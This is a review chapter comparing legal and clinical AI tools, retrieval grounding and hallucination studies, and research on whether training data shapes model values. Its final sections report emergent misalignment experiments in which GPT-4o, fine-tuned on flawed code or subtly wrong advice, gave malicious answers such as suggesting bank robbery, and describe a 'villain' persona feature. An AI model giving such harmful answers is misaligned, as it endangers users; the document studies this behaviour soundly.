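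The company also tested how much the databases contributed. On legal tasks, editors preferred the full system, with its databases and detailed instructions, to the model alone in 41% of comparisons, and preferred the model alone in 40%. Yet the full system beat a version that had only the news search by 57% to 24%. News search may have distracted the model from legal questions, or the detailed instructions may have offset some of the benefit of the databases. The company changed the tools and instructions together, so the results don't separate these effects.

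The tie weakens the idea that Thomson won mainly because it could consult better documents. It doesn't show that the databases are useless, because an editor can prefer an answer without checking each citation, and may like a fluent answer from memory as much as one with sources. Access to better documents is also the main selling point of legal search tools, whose error rates independent researchers have measured.

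On general tasks, Thomson's lead was smaller, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 9.3 points higher than Thomson for usefulness. Access to sources may explain part of this, since Thomson couldn't search the web in the study. In other company tests, all the models could use only the web as a source, and the company described Thomson as broadly competitive, according to SiliconANGLE. However, *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* reports that Thomson was about 15 points behind GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 on factuality.

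### What remains untested

The comparison with Qwen shows the combined effect of every training stage. As with Galactica, there is no matching model trained on ordinary text to show what the professional text contributed. The experiment that left out continued pretraining doesn't fully isolate that contribution, because later stages also drew questions and answers from the publisher's documents.

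The results include no measure of calibration, so Thomson's more complete answers could come with more overconfidence, less, or the same amount. Thomson went through several rounds of the preference training that Nakkiran and colleagues linked to miscalibration. The tests for missing facts and unanswerable questions come closest to measuring calibration, but neither compares the model's confidence with its accuracy.

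Thomson Reuters also tested its own product, in part with benchmarks it had written. Some of these closely resemble the training, because experts wrote everyday legal questions for both and judge models graded the answers against similar criteria. The company's publications also report different results. One gives Thomson 35.2% on a set of hard legal problems called PRBench and puts it ahead of every leading model tested. The technical report gives 31.6%, only 0.1 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8.

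There is still little outside evidence. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, ran the large Thomson on three of its benchmarks. The model scored 73.4% on legal research, 44.0% on tax questions and 39.0% on financial analysis. These figures are independent, but without matching results for Qwen, they can't show what the training added.

Thomson Reuters also gave a group of academics access before the launch. The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* reports on two whom the company quoted in its announcement. Jonathan Choi, a law professor at Washington University, asked Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude questions from a corporate tax course. All three answered correctly, but Choi preferred Thomson's answers, partly because they linked to treatises. Samuel Dahan, who directs legal AI labs at Queen's and Cornell, found the quality of Thomson's citations "generally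 competitive" with that of leading models. Neither result suggests that Thomson is more accurate than its rivals.

The company has released the small model's weights for academic and non-commercial use, so researchers can now test it. They could compare its calibration and how often it declines to answer with those of Qwen3.6-35B. The large model's weights remain private, so outsiders can't examine them to find out why it, unlike the small model, became worse at rejecting overruled cases.

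## Legal and clinical tools that answer from curated libraries

A publisher can also have a model search a curated library each time a user asks a question, without changing the model's weights. This method, called grounding, should help most with rare details that the model never learned. Legal publishers sold their first AI tools on the promise of grounding. In 2023 LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content in Westlaw.

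### Where a grounded answer can go wrong

To ground an answer in the library, software searches it for documents that resemble the question and gives a language model a limited number of passages. The model reads them along with the question, writes an answer and cites its sources. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) examines how legal tools fail at this, and *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) does the same for medical questions. Their examples show that errors can enter at every step.

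Most search systems rank passages by how similar their text is to the question, so they can return passages that share its words but not its subject. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, one search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the model used them in its answer. In law, finding the right documents can take as much reasoning as answering the question. One bar exam question is about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The case depends on negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool, retrieved documents about dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases.

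Selecting passages is difficult because a legal library holds overruled cases alongside valid ones, and a medical library can hold retracted papers. A passage may be on the right subject but come from the wrong court, or from before the law changed. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered a question about a bankruptcy deadline with a case about deadlines in tax court.

A model that retrieves the right passage can still misread it. Court opinions repeat both sides' arguments, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research presented a policy of the company behind the online game Second Life, the defendant in the case, as the court's own view. Medical evidence raises a similar problem. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), ten models scored at least 0.975 out of 1 on knowledge of clinical guidelines but averaged 0.165 on matching evidence to real-world laboratory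 cases. The benchmark does not test search tools, but a tool that finds the right guideline still has to apply it to the patient.

The model can add claims that don't appear in the passages it is given. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. It also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without naming the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written its answer and leaves out any case marked as bad law. If so, the statements most likely to be wrong are the hardest to check, because their citations are missing.

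These failures include false claims and true claims with bad citations, which the Stanford study separates. A response is incorrect if it contains any false information. It is misgrounded if its information is correct but a key claim cites a source that does not support it. For example, an answer saying that the US Constitution protects the right to same-sex marriage is properly grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Both incorrect and misgrounded responses count as hallucinations, since a misgrounded response makes a false claim about its source. Refusals and correct answers that cite nothing for their key claims count as incomplete.

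LexisNexis used a narrower definition, promising only that its linked citations were free of hallucination. An answer can meet that definition and still mislead. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case that a different judge had decided.

### Lexis and Westlaw in 2024

The Stanford team put together 202 questions and registered them before the test to avoid suspicion that they had picked ones the tools had failed. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams. Another 70 concerned differences between courts or changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. Between March and May 2024, the researchers tested three legal tools and GPT-4 on the questions and graded every answer by hand. Another grader, working only from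 the written criteria, agreed with the original grade on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

The last column of the table, calculated from the others, leaves out incomplete responses.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

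Ask Practical Law AI had the most carefully curated library of the three. It searched only about 90,000 guides and other resources that the company's own lawyers had written or selected. Because this library lacked the cases and statutes that many questions required, the tool was far more likely to give an incomplete response. It still hallucinated as often as Lexis+ AI, and it gave less than half as many complete answers. One response presented "undue burden" on women as the current test for abortion laws, although the Supreme Court had abandoned that test in 2022. All three articles it cited discuss the change, and the title of one mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*.

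The researchers looked for likely causes by comparing each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. Poor search contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when the retrieved documents seemed relevant. A better library would not have prevented most of these reasoning errors.

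Westlaw's tool also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and an answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a single error. If each statement independently had a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 statements would contain an error 18% of the time, and one with 16 statements 28% of the time. Length could therefore explain a good part of the gap in hallucination rates between the two tools. That wouldn't make the longer answers safer to use, because a lawyer has to check every statement.

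All three legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but the comparison favored them. GPT-4 had no documents to search, and it was instructed to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which left it little room to admit that it didn't know. Even so, when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted it only after the first results came out, so the team tested that tool later than the others. One of the company's executives had said in February 2024 that grounding reduced the tool's hallucinations "to nearly zero". LexisNexis released a second version of its own tool after the test and said it promised "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucination. A fairer objection is that the questions were harder than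 those lawyers usually ask. Magesh and colleagues accept this and do not offer their figures as error rates for everyday use. They wanted to know whether grounding had solved the problem, as the companies claimed, and a rate of one in six on hard questions shows that it hadn't.

### Legal tools and ChatGPT in 2025

These figures are out of date. The tools have changed, and ChatGPT now searches the web by default, so lawyers are no longer choosing between a specialised tool and a general model that can't look anything up. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, is a newer comparison. It tested ChatGPT, three specialised legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers working without generative AI on 200 questions about US law supplied by large law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the anonymised answers.

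When they gave an answer, the legal tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal tools scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources. ChatGPT had better sources only on questions that required the most recent information. For accuracy, citations and presentation combined, all four products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. The lawyers scored lower partly because their short answers left out points on the graders' lists.

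A curated library therefore seems to have improved the citations much more than the answers. Thomson Reuters' own 2026 study fits this, since legal editors preferred Thomson with its databases about as often as Thomson without them.

In eight cases ChatGPT reported that it couldn't find the right source but, unlike the specialised tools, still answered from memory and earned partial credit. Midpage also failed to find documents eight times. Vals AI's scoring gives no points for a bare refusal, so it rewards a good guess, as most benchmarks do.

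The test was easier than real research in one respect, because each question specified the jurisdiction. It also provides little evidence about the tools in the Stanford study. Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders were missing. If vendors withdraw when they do badly, the published scores will overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

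### Medical tools and general models

Among clinical tools, OpenEvidence answers questions from the medical literature, and the company claims that about 40% of US physicians use it. UpToDate Expert AI draws on UpToDate, a long-established clinical reference. Early impressions of OpenEvidence were very good. One reviewer in *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) found its answers "essentially free from hallucinations" and considered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini unreliable for anything beyond basic medical information.

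By late 2025 the general models had improved a great deal. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared both clinical tools with three general models on 500 licensing-exam questions from MedQA and 500 prompts from HealthBench. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The table gives the results as percentages.

| | MedQA | HealthBench |
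|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4 | 87.7 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 75.2 |

OpenEvidence had advertised a perfect score on licensing exam questions, but it scored lower than Claude on MedQA, by a margin small enough to be due to chance. The gap on HealthBench was much wider, but it came mainly from completeness, communication and awareness of context, and the comparison of the two groups found no significant difference in accuracy. The grader came from the same company as the top scorer.

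A revised version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, with newer general models and three AI judges. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) recounts the dispute that followed. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging "irredeemable methodological flaws" and an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a rival product, and had published the paper after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that his team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that outsiders could not reproduce the results because the researchers had published only some of the questions.

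OpenEvidence's main technical complaint was contamination, meaning that the general models had already seen the benchmark questions. Kucharski reports in *Benchmark bickering* that the company supported this by entering common benchmark questions into other models. The complaint is plausible for MedQA, which has been public for years. The journal's reviewers had raised a similar point, and the researchers responded by adding 100 questions that doctors had asked at work. Twelve physicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and the general models came out ahead again, a result that contamination can't easily explain.

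Later that June came a study with the opposite result. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, took 620 questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence. They showed 149 physicians pairs of anonymous answers to questions in their own specialty, and asked which was better. The general models could search the web. For each system the researchers calculated

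win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

where a tie counts as neither. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%. OpenEvidence also came first in usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking. Its lead on accuracy shrank to 14.1% on questions from HealthBench, but did not disappear.

None of the study's researchers worked for OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half already had OpenEvidence accounts, and those without one favoured it by a smaller margin. But three general models that judged the same pairs of answers also mostly put OpenEvidence first, although GPT-5.5 tended to favour its own. Familiarity with the product is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead.

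It is less clear what the physicians' ratings measured. They spent a median of about two minutes reading each pair of answers and rating them on five qualities, which is long enough to form a preference but not to check a dose against a trial. Every system was rated ahead on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter one. The physicians did not see the citations in the main comparison, yet OpenEvidence's widest lead, of 39 points, was for the quality of its sources. They must have judged the sources from the wording of the answers, perhaps from mentions of guidelines and trials.

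Both studies may be right, but about different questions. Feng and colleagues note that the 100 questions in the *Nature Medicine* study came from a hospital system's version of ChatGPT. Their own questions came from OpenEvidence. Each kind of tool therefore did better on questions that doctors had chosen to ask it. Adam Rodman, a physician who was not involved in the *Nature Medicine* study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

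Neither study shows what the curated library contributed, because OpenEvidence also differs from Claude and Gemini in its underlying model, instructions and style. Isolating the library's effect would require comparing the same model with and without the documents.

### The same model with and without documents

Kim, Sohn and colleagues made that comparison with GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They used 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the licensing exam. They drew up a list of 1,924 essential facts from expert answers, about ten per question. A search system that developers commonly use in medicine retrieved 16 passages for each question from a mixed medical collection. Eighteen medical experts made more than 80,000 separate judgements of the passages, citations and answers.

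Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages contained any of the essential facts. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages contained any, and all the passages together covered 40.7% of the facts. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were relevant, and GPT-4o cited only about half of the relevant passages it had received.

The models also cited works that the search had not retrieved, which made up 11% of GPT-4o's references and 35% of Llama's. The researchers checked a sample of these by hand and could not confirm the existence of 13% of those from GPT-4o and 77% of those from Llama. If that sample was typical, more than a quarter of all Llama's references could not be verified, even though the search had supplied real documents.

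The next table shows how the documents changed the answers. The last three rows give the share of essential facts the answers included, grouped by what happened to the supporting evidence.

| | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with documents | Llama alone | Llama with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated factual | 68.0% | 62.0% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| Facts included: evidence found and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
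| Facts included: evidence found, not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Facts included: evidence not found | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

GPT-4o gave 12 fewer factual answers out of 200 when it had documents than when it didn't. The drop is modest, but companies sell giving models documents as a cure for hallucination. In one case GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen because a study it cited had used that dose, though the study did not examine safety.

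The bottom row shows that when the search missed the evidence for a fact, Llama left out facts it had included when answering from memory. The documents seem to have limited the answer to what they contained. A doctor would find this hard to notice, because an answer that omits a warning can read as well as one that includes it.

The researchers then tried to fix the search. They had the model reason about the question first, used that reasoning to write a better search query, and trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. They tested this version on five sets of exam-style questions and on clinical cases published in the journal *JAMA*. These figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy compared with the same model without documents.

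| | Exam questions: ordinary search | Exam questions: enhanced | *JAMA* cases: ordinary search | *JAMA* cases: enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Weaker models gained more from documents. GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, did worse with ordinary search and no better with the enhanced version. Its training had probably already covered most of what standard medical texts contain, so the passages added little except possible distraction. For the two Llama models, a collection that combined medical references with Wikipedia and other sources helped on every type of question, while medical references alone lowered accuracy on the *JAMA* cases. The more selective library may have done worse because it gave the search less to find.

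The repair has limits. In one child's case, the model first suspected the wrong infection, so the search covered that infection and missed the right one. In a sample of *JAMA* cases, more than a third of the passages the enhanced version cited were still irrelevant. The tests also leave out the situations where documents should help most. Exam questions rarely cover a guideline published last month or a hospital's own protocols, which a model can't have learned. The results justify testing a grounded system against the same model without documents, but not giving up on grounding.

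### Answering from incomplete documents

An honest tool should say when its search has missed the evidence. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Google, examined whether models do this. It calls a set of documents sufficient if they contain enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a document that says only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because Ali could live in Paris, Texas. The document becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

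This definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so software can apply it while a tool is in use. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult test cases. But a set of documents can be sufficient and still wrong, since an outdated article may contain a clear answer to the question.

The researchers used three sets of general-knowledge questions with accompanying documents. In one set, Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, the documents did not contain enough information to answer 55.4% of the questions. The researchers then compared how often models declined to answer with and without documents.

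| | Declined without documents | Declined with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

A drop in this table can be good, because a model that finds the answer in a document should stop declining. Gemini's 100% probably reflects its instructions rather than doubts about each question. The problem is that when the documents were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining, though Claude declined more than the others. Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any documents, even unhelpful ones, makes a model more confident. They did not measure the models' confidence with and without documents, so this remains a hypothesis.

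Even when the documents were sufficient, the models often gave wrong answers, and they still usually did so more often than they declined to answer. Better search alone would therefore not be enough to prevent these errors.

Declining to answer whenever the documents are insufficient would prevent some errors but also lose many correct answers. The leading models were right on 35% to 62% of such questions, because they already knew the answer, filled a gap from memory or guessed correctly. Whether a model should answer them depends on how much harm an error would do. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, a model that answers 100 such questions gains 24 points if it gets 62 right and loses 30 if it gets 35 right.

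The researchers therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence in its answer:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficient))

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and the researchers fitted a, b and c to examples of right and wrong answers. The tool declines to answer when the estimated chance of an error is above the developer's chosen threshold. A hospital could set the threshold low and accept fewer answers. To measure the confidence of expensive models, the researchers asked for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. For each open model, they sampled 20 answers and had the model judge repeatedly whether they were correct.

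They judged the method by the share of given answers that were right, at each rate of declining to answer. In the 100-question example at the start, Model C answers 60 questions and gets 57 right, so it scores 95%. Adding the sufficiency label raised this score by more than 5 points over confidence alone for Gemini on one collection, when it answered about 70% of the questions. For Google's smaller Gemma model, the gain was more than 10 points at the strictest thresholds. On Musique, where Gemma got only 18.4% of the questions right, c was zero and the label made no difference.

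Fine-tuning worked less well. The researchers trained models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the answers, as Gekhman and colleagues and the developers of phi-4 had done. The fine-tuned models often gave more right answers but still gave more wrong answers than refusals. For one model, Mistral, the training could raise the refusal rate only by reducing the number of correct answers.

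A developer can also tell a model to check its evidence. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested this on four models with medical questions, some of which lacked clinical details or test results. It compared 1,200 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair written with the instruction and the other without. The gain in safety depended on the judge, and the loss of helpfulness varied by model, so a developer would have to test the instruction on each model.

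The Google study tested 2024 models on general questions, with documents from Wikipedia and the web rather than law reports or clinical guidelines. A professional library might produce a smaller effect, because its documents are more reliable, or a larger one, because a passage from a respected journal looks like a better basis for an answer. The Stanford results suggest that legal tools vary widely. Ask Practical Law AI refused the vast majority of questions that contained a false assumption, while Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often answered them and corrected the mistake.

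### Citations and trust

Magesh and colleagues argue that a real citation attached to a wrong claim is more dangerous than an invented one. A lawyer can catch an invented case by searching for it and finding nothing. If the case is real, the lawyer has to read it, check that it is still good law and compare it with the claim to find the error. Checking every citation this way uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

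Lawyers sometimes trust AI output they should have checked. According to Vals AI, by October 2025 there were more than 370 reported incidents worldwide of court submissions prepared with AI that contained invented citations or faulty legal analysis. These incidents show that professionals accept wrong answers with citations, but not that the citations persuaded them. To test that, researchers would have to show two groups the same wrong answer, include citations for only one group, and compare how many people in each group believed it.

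The OpenEvidence study came close to this design by showing citations to a randomly chosen third of its physicians and only the text to the rest. OpenEvidence led in both groups, so visible citations did not create its lead. But the physicians were comparing two answers rather than deciding whether to act on one, and the researchers did not analyse wrong answers separately. The physicians who saw only text still had opinions about which answer had better sources. This suggests that readers can credit an answer with good evidence because of how it is written, even if they never look at the evidence.

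Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence, partly because it gives references for its claims. He added that it would be "crazy" to follow all its recommendations for every patient.

The link between relevant citations and true statements varies by model. In the medical experiment with Llama, 94.0% of statements that cited a relevant passage were true, compared with 85.3% of those that cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. An irrelevant citation from GPT-4o, the stronger model, was therefore only a slight sign that the statement was false. A doctor who checked a few of these statements against other references would usually find them correct, and might stop checking before reaching a false one.

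## Does better text give a model better values?

A model can give correct answers and still insult people, help a user do harm, or act against its developers' wishes. Developers sometimes hope that better training text will improve this behavior too. They may expect text free of abuse to make a model less abusive, correct professional advice to keep it from behaving badly, or text about good conduct to teach it to behave well. Researchers have tested all three ideas, mostly on small models, with differing results.

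### Filtering out toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, changing one thing about the training text each time. To filter for toxicity, they removed web pages that scored above a chosen limit on Perspective API, a tool that scores text from 0 to 1 for insults, threats and obscenity. They then measured how much toxic text the model produced and how well it recognised toxic text after fine-tuning. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all the pages.

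| Pages removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, so better text does improve a model's behaviour in that simple sense. It also made the model worse at recognising abuse, which matters if the model will be used for moderation, and worse at answering questions. Some of the loss in question answering may come from having less training text. But removing the least toxic pages also shrank the corpus, and the model trained on what remained answered questions better.

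A quality filter, which kept pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, improved question answering but raised toxic output by 7% to 11%. Longpre and colleagues could not explain the increase, since removing the highest-quality pages also raised toxic output. They trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the increase. Either way, developers can't assume that well-written text is harmless. In one of the collections the researchers used, books scored high on quality but contained the most profanity and sexual content.

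In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared removing harmful text with rewriting it. They rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. Every model then received the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and afterwards all of them refused reliably. Because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, the researchers next fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

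| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages rated 0, plus rewritten versions of pages rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on pages rated 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think it had never seen harmful material and so had not learned how to respond to it. The difference is only 5 points and may not replicate, but there is no sign that removing the less safe pages helped on its own.

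Adding text about the harm worked better. One original page offered a picture postcard of a lynching in Minnesota, with a notice inviting comments. In the rewritten version, a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The refusals are dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. The moral education consists of articles based on those dialogues. Some of the improvement may come from training on the same kinds of request that appear in the tests. But every model was trained to refuse during instruction tuning, and the ones also trained on refusals in pretraining retained the behaviour better.

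### When toxic text helps

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and deliberately added abusive text to the training data. They pretrained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The table gives the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of the models' responses to prompts from a test called ToxiGen.

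| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. After any of the corrections it was less toxic, although the difference was small for instructions and example answers. Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and harmed the 4chan model more, so weak steering is the more useful comparison. The weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, and its general ability suffered much less.

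The proposed explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. If each concept i corresponds to a direction vᵢ of length 1 in the model's internal space, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

A value of 0 means that the model can change this concept without disturbing any other. A model has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. With 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more. In a model of this size, Li and colleagues found that rare concepts were more entangled than common ones. A model that has seen little abuse may therefore store toxicity in a direction that it also uses for another concept, so that steering it away from toxicity damages that concept too.

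The evidence for this in the larger models is indirect. Simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately when the model's training text included 4chan posts. But steering worked less well once 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the text. The right share for a large model is unknown.

These experiments all indicate that a model needs to see some abusive text to recognise and avoid abuse. A model trained only on journals would probably produce little abuse unprompted, but its developers might find it harder to correct the abuse that remained.

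### Bad advice in one field, bad conduct in others

Polite text can still be wrong, and training a model on wrong advice can change how it behaves on very different subjects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with professional advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if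 it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned. When a user needed cash quickly, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting money. Subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones. Models trained on correct answers in the same fields did not become misaligned, so the errors caused the misalignment, not the narrow subject.

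Wang and colleagues looked for the mechanism with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler components. One component became much more active in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, during pretraining. Because a villain would give bad advice, they think training on such advice also strengthens the villain's other behaviour.

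The effect also occurs in open models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time.

Mixing in other text can prevent much of this. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on data that was half ordinary chat and half risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement of extreme sports. Only one of the six became clearly misaligned, and 18% of its answers were misaligned.

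### How much of the advice has to be correct

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, each from one field (coding, finance, health or law), and varied the share of correct answers from 10% to 90%. They then asked the model 100 questions from the same field, along with unrelated questions to see whether its conduct had changed. These are the results for law.

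| Correct training answers | Dangerous legal answers: obvious errors | Dangerous legal answers: subtle errors | Harmful answers elsewhere: obvious errors | Harmful answers elsewhere: subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 76% | 29.7% | 46.5% |
| 25% | 37% | 9% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before the additional training, GPT-4o gave no dangerous legal answers. Finance followed a similar pattern, and the model gave no harmful answers outside finance once half of the training answers were correct. The published table of the model's behavior after health training repeats the finance figures, probably by mistake. According to the paper's text and charts, health followed the same broad pattern, except that subtle errors did no more harm than obvious ones. Harm was noticeable only when about three quarters or more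 of the health training answers were wrong.

The paper's conclusions from these figures conflict. According to the abstract, 10% to 25% of wrong data sharply lowers performance, but in the results section the effect is described as insignificant. Dangerous answers almost disappeared at those levels, but the model also gave far fewer "excellent" answers in law, finance and health. The judge model gave that rating to 78 of the untouched model's 100 legal answers, compared with 9 after training on 90% correct data. The number fell from 89 to 16 in finance and from 92 to 42 in health, but only from 24 to 20 in coding.

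The remaining errors probably didn't cause this drop. If they had, a model trained on 90% correct answers should do clearly better than one trained on 75%. When the errors were obvious, the two models gave 9 and 5 excellent answers in law, 16 and 14 in finance, and 42 and 44 in health. A better explanation is fine-tuning itself, which perhaps teaches a plainer style of answer. Ouyang and colleagues could have checked this by training a model on entirely correct answers, but the point labelled 100% correct in their charts is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning.

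The table also doesn't show that a corpus is safe once half of it is correct. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when only 25% of the health answers contained subtle errors, though with code it took 75%. Ouyang and colleagues found no misalignment from code even at 90%, but their test may have been less sensitive. Wang and colleagues also saw the villain-like component become more active when just 5% of the examples were wrong, before the model's answers changed.

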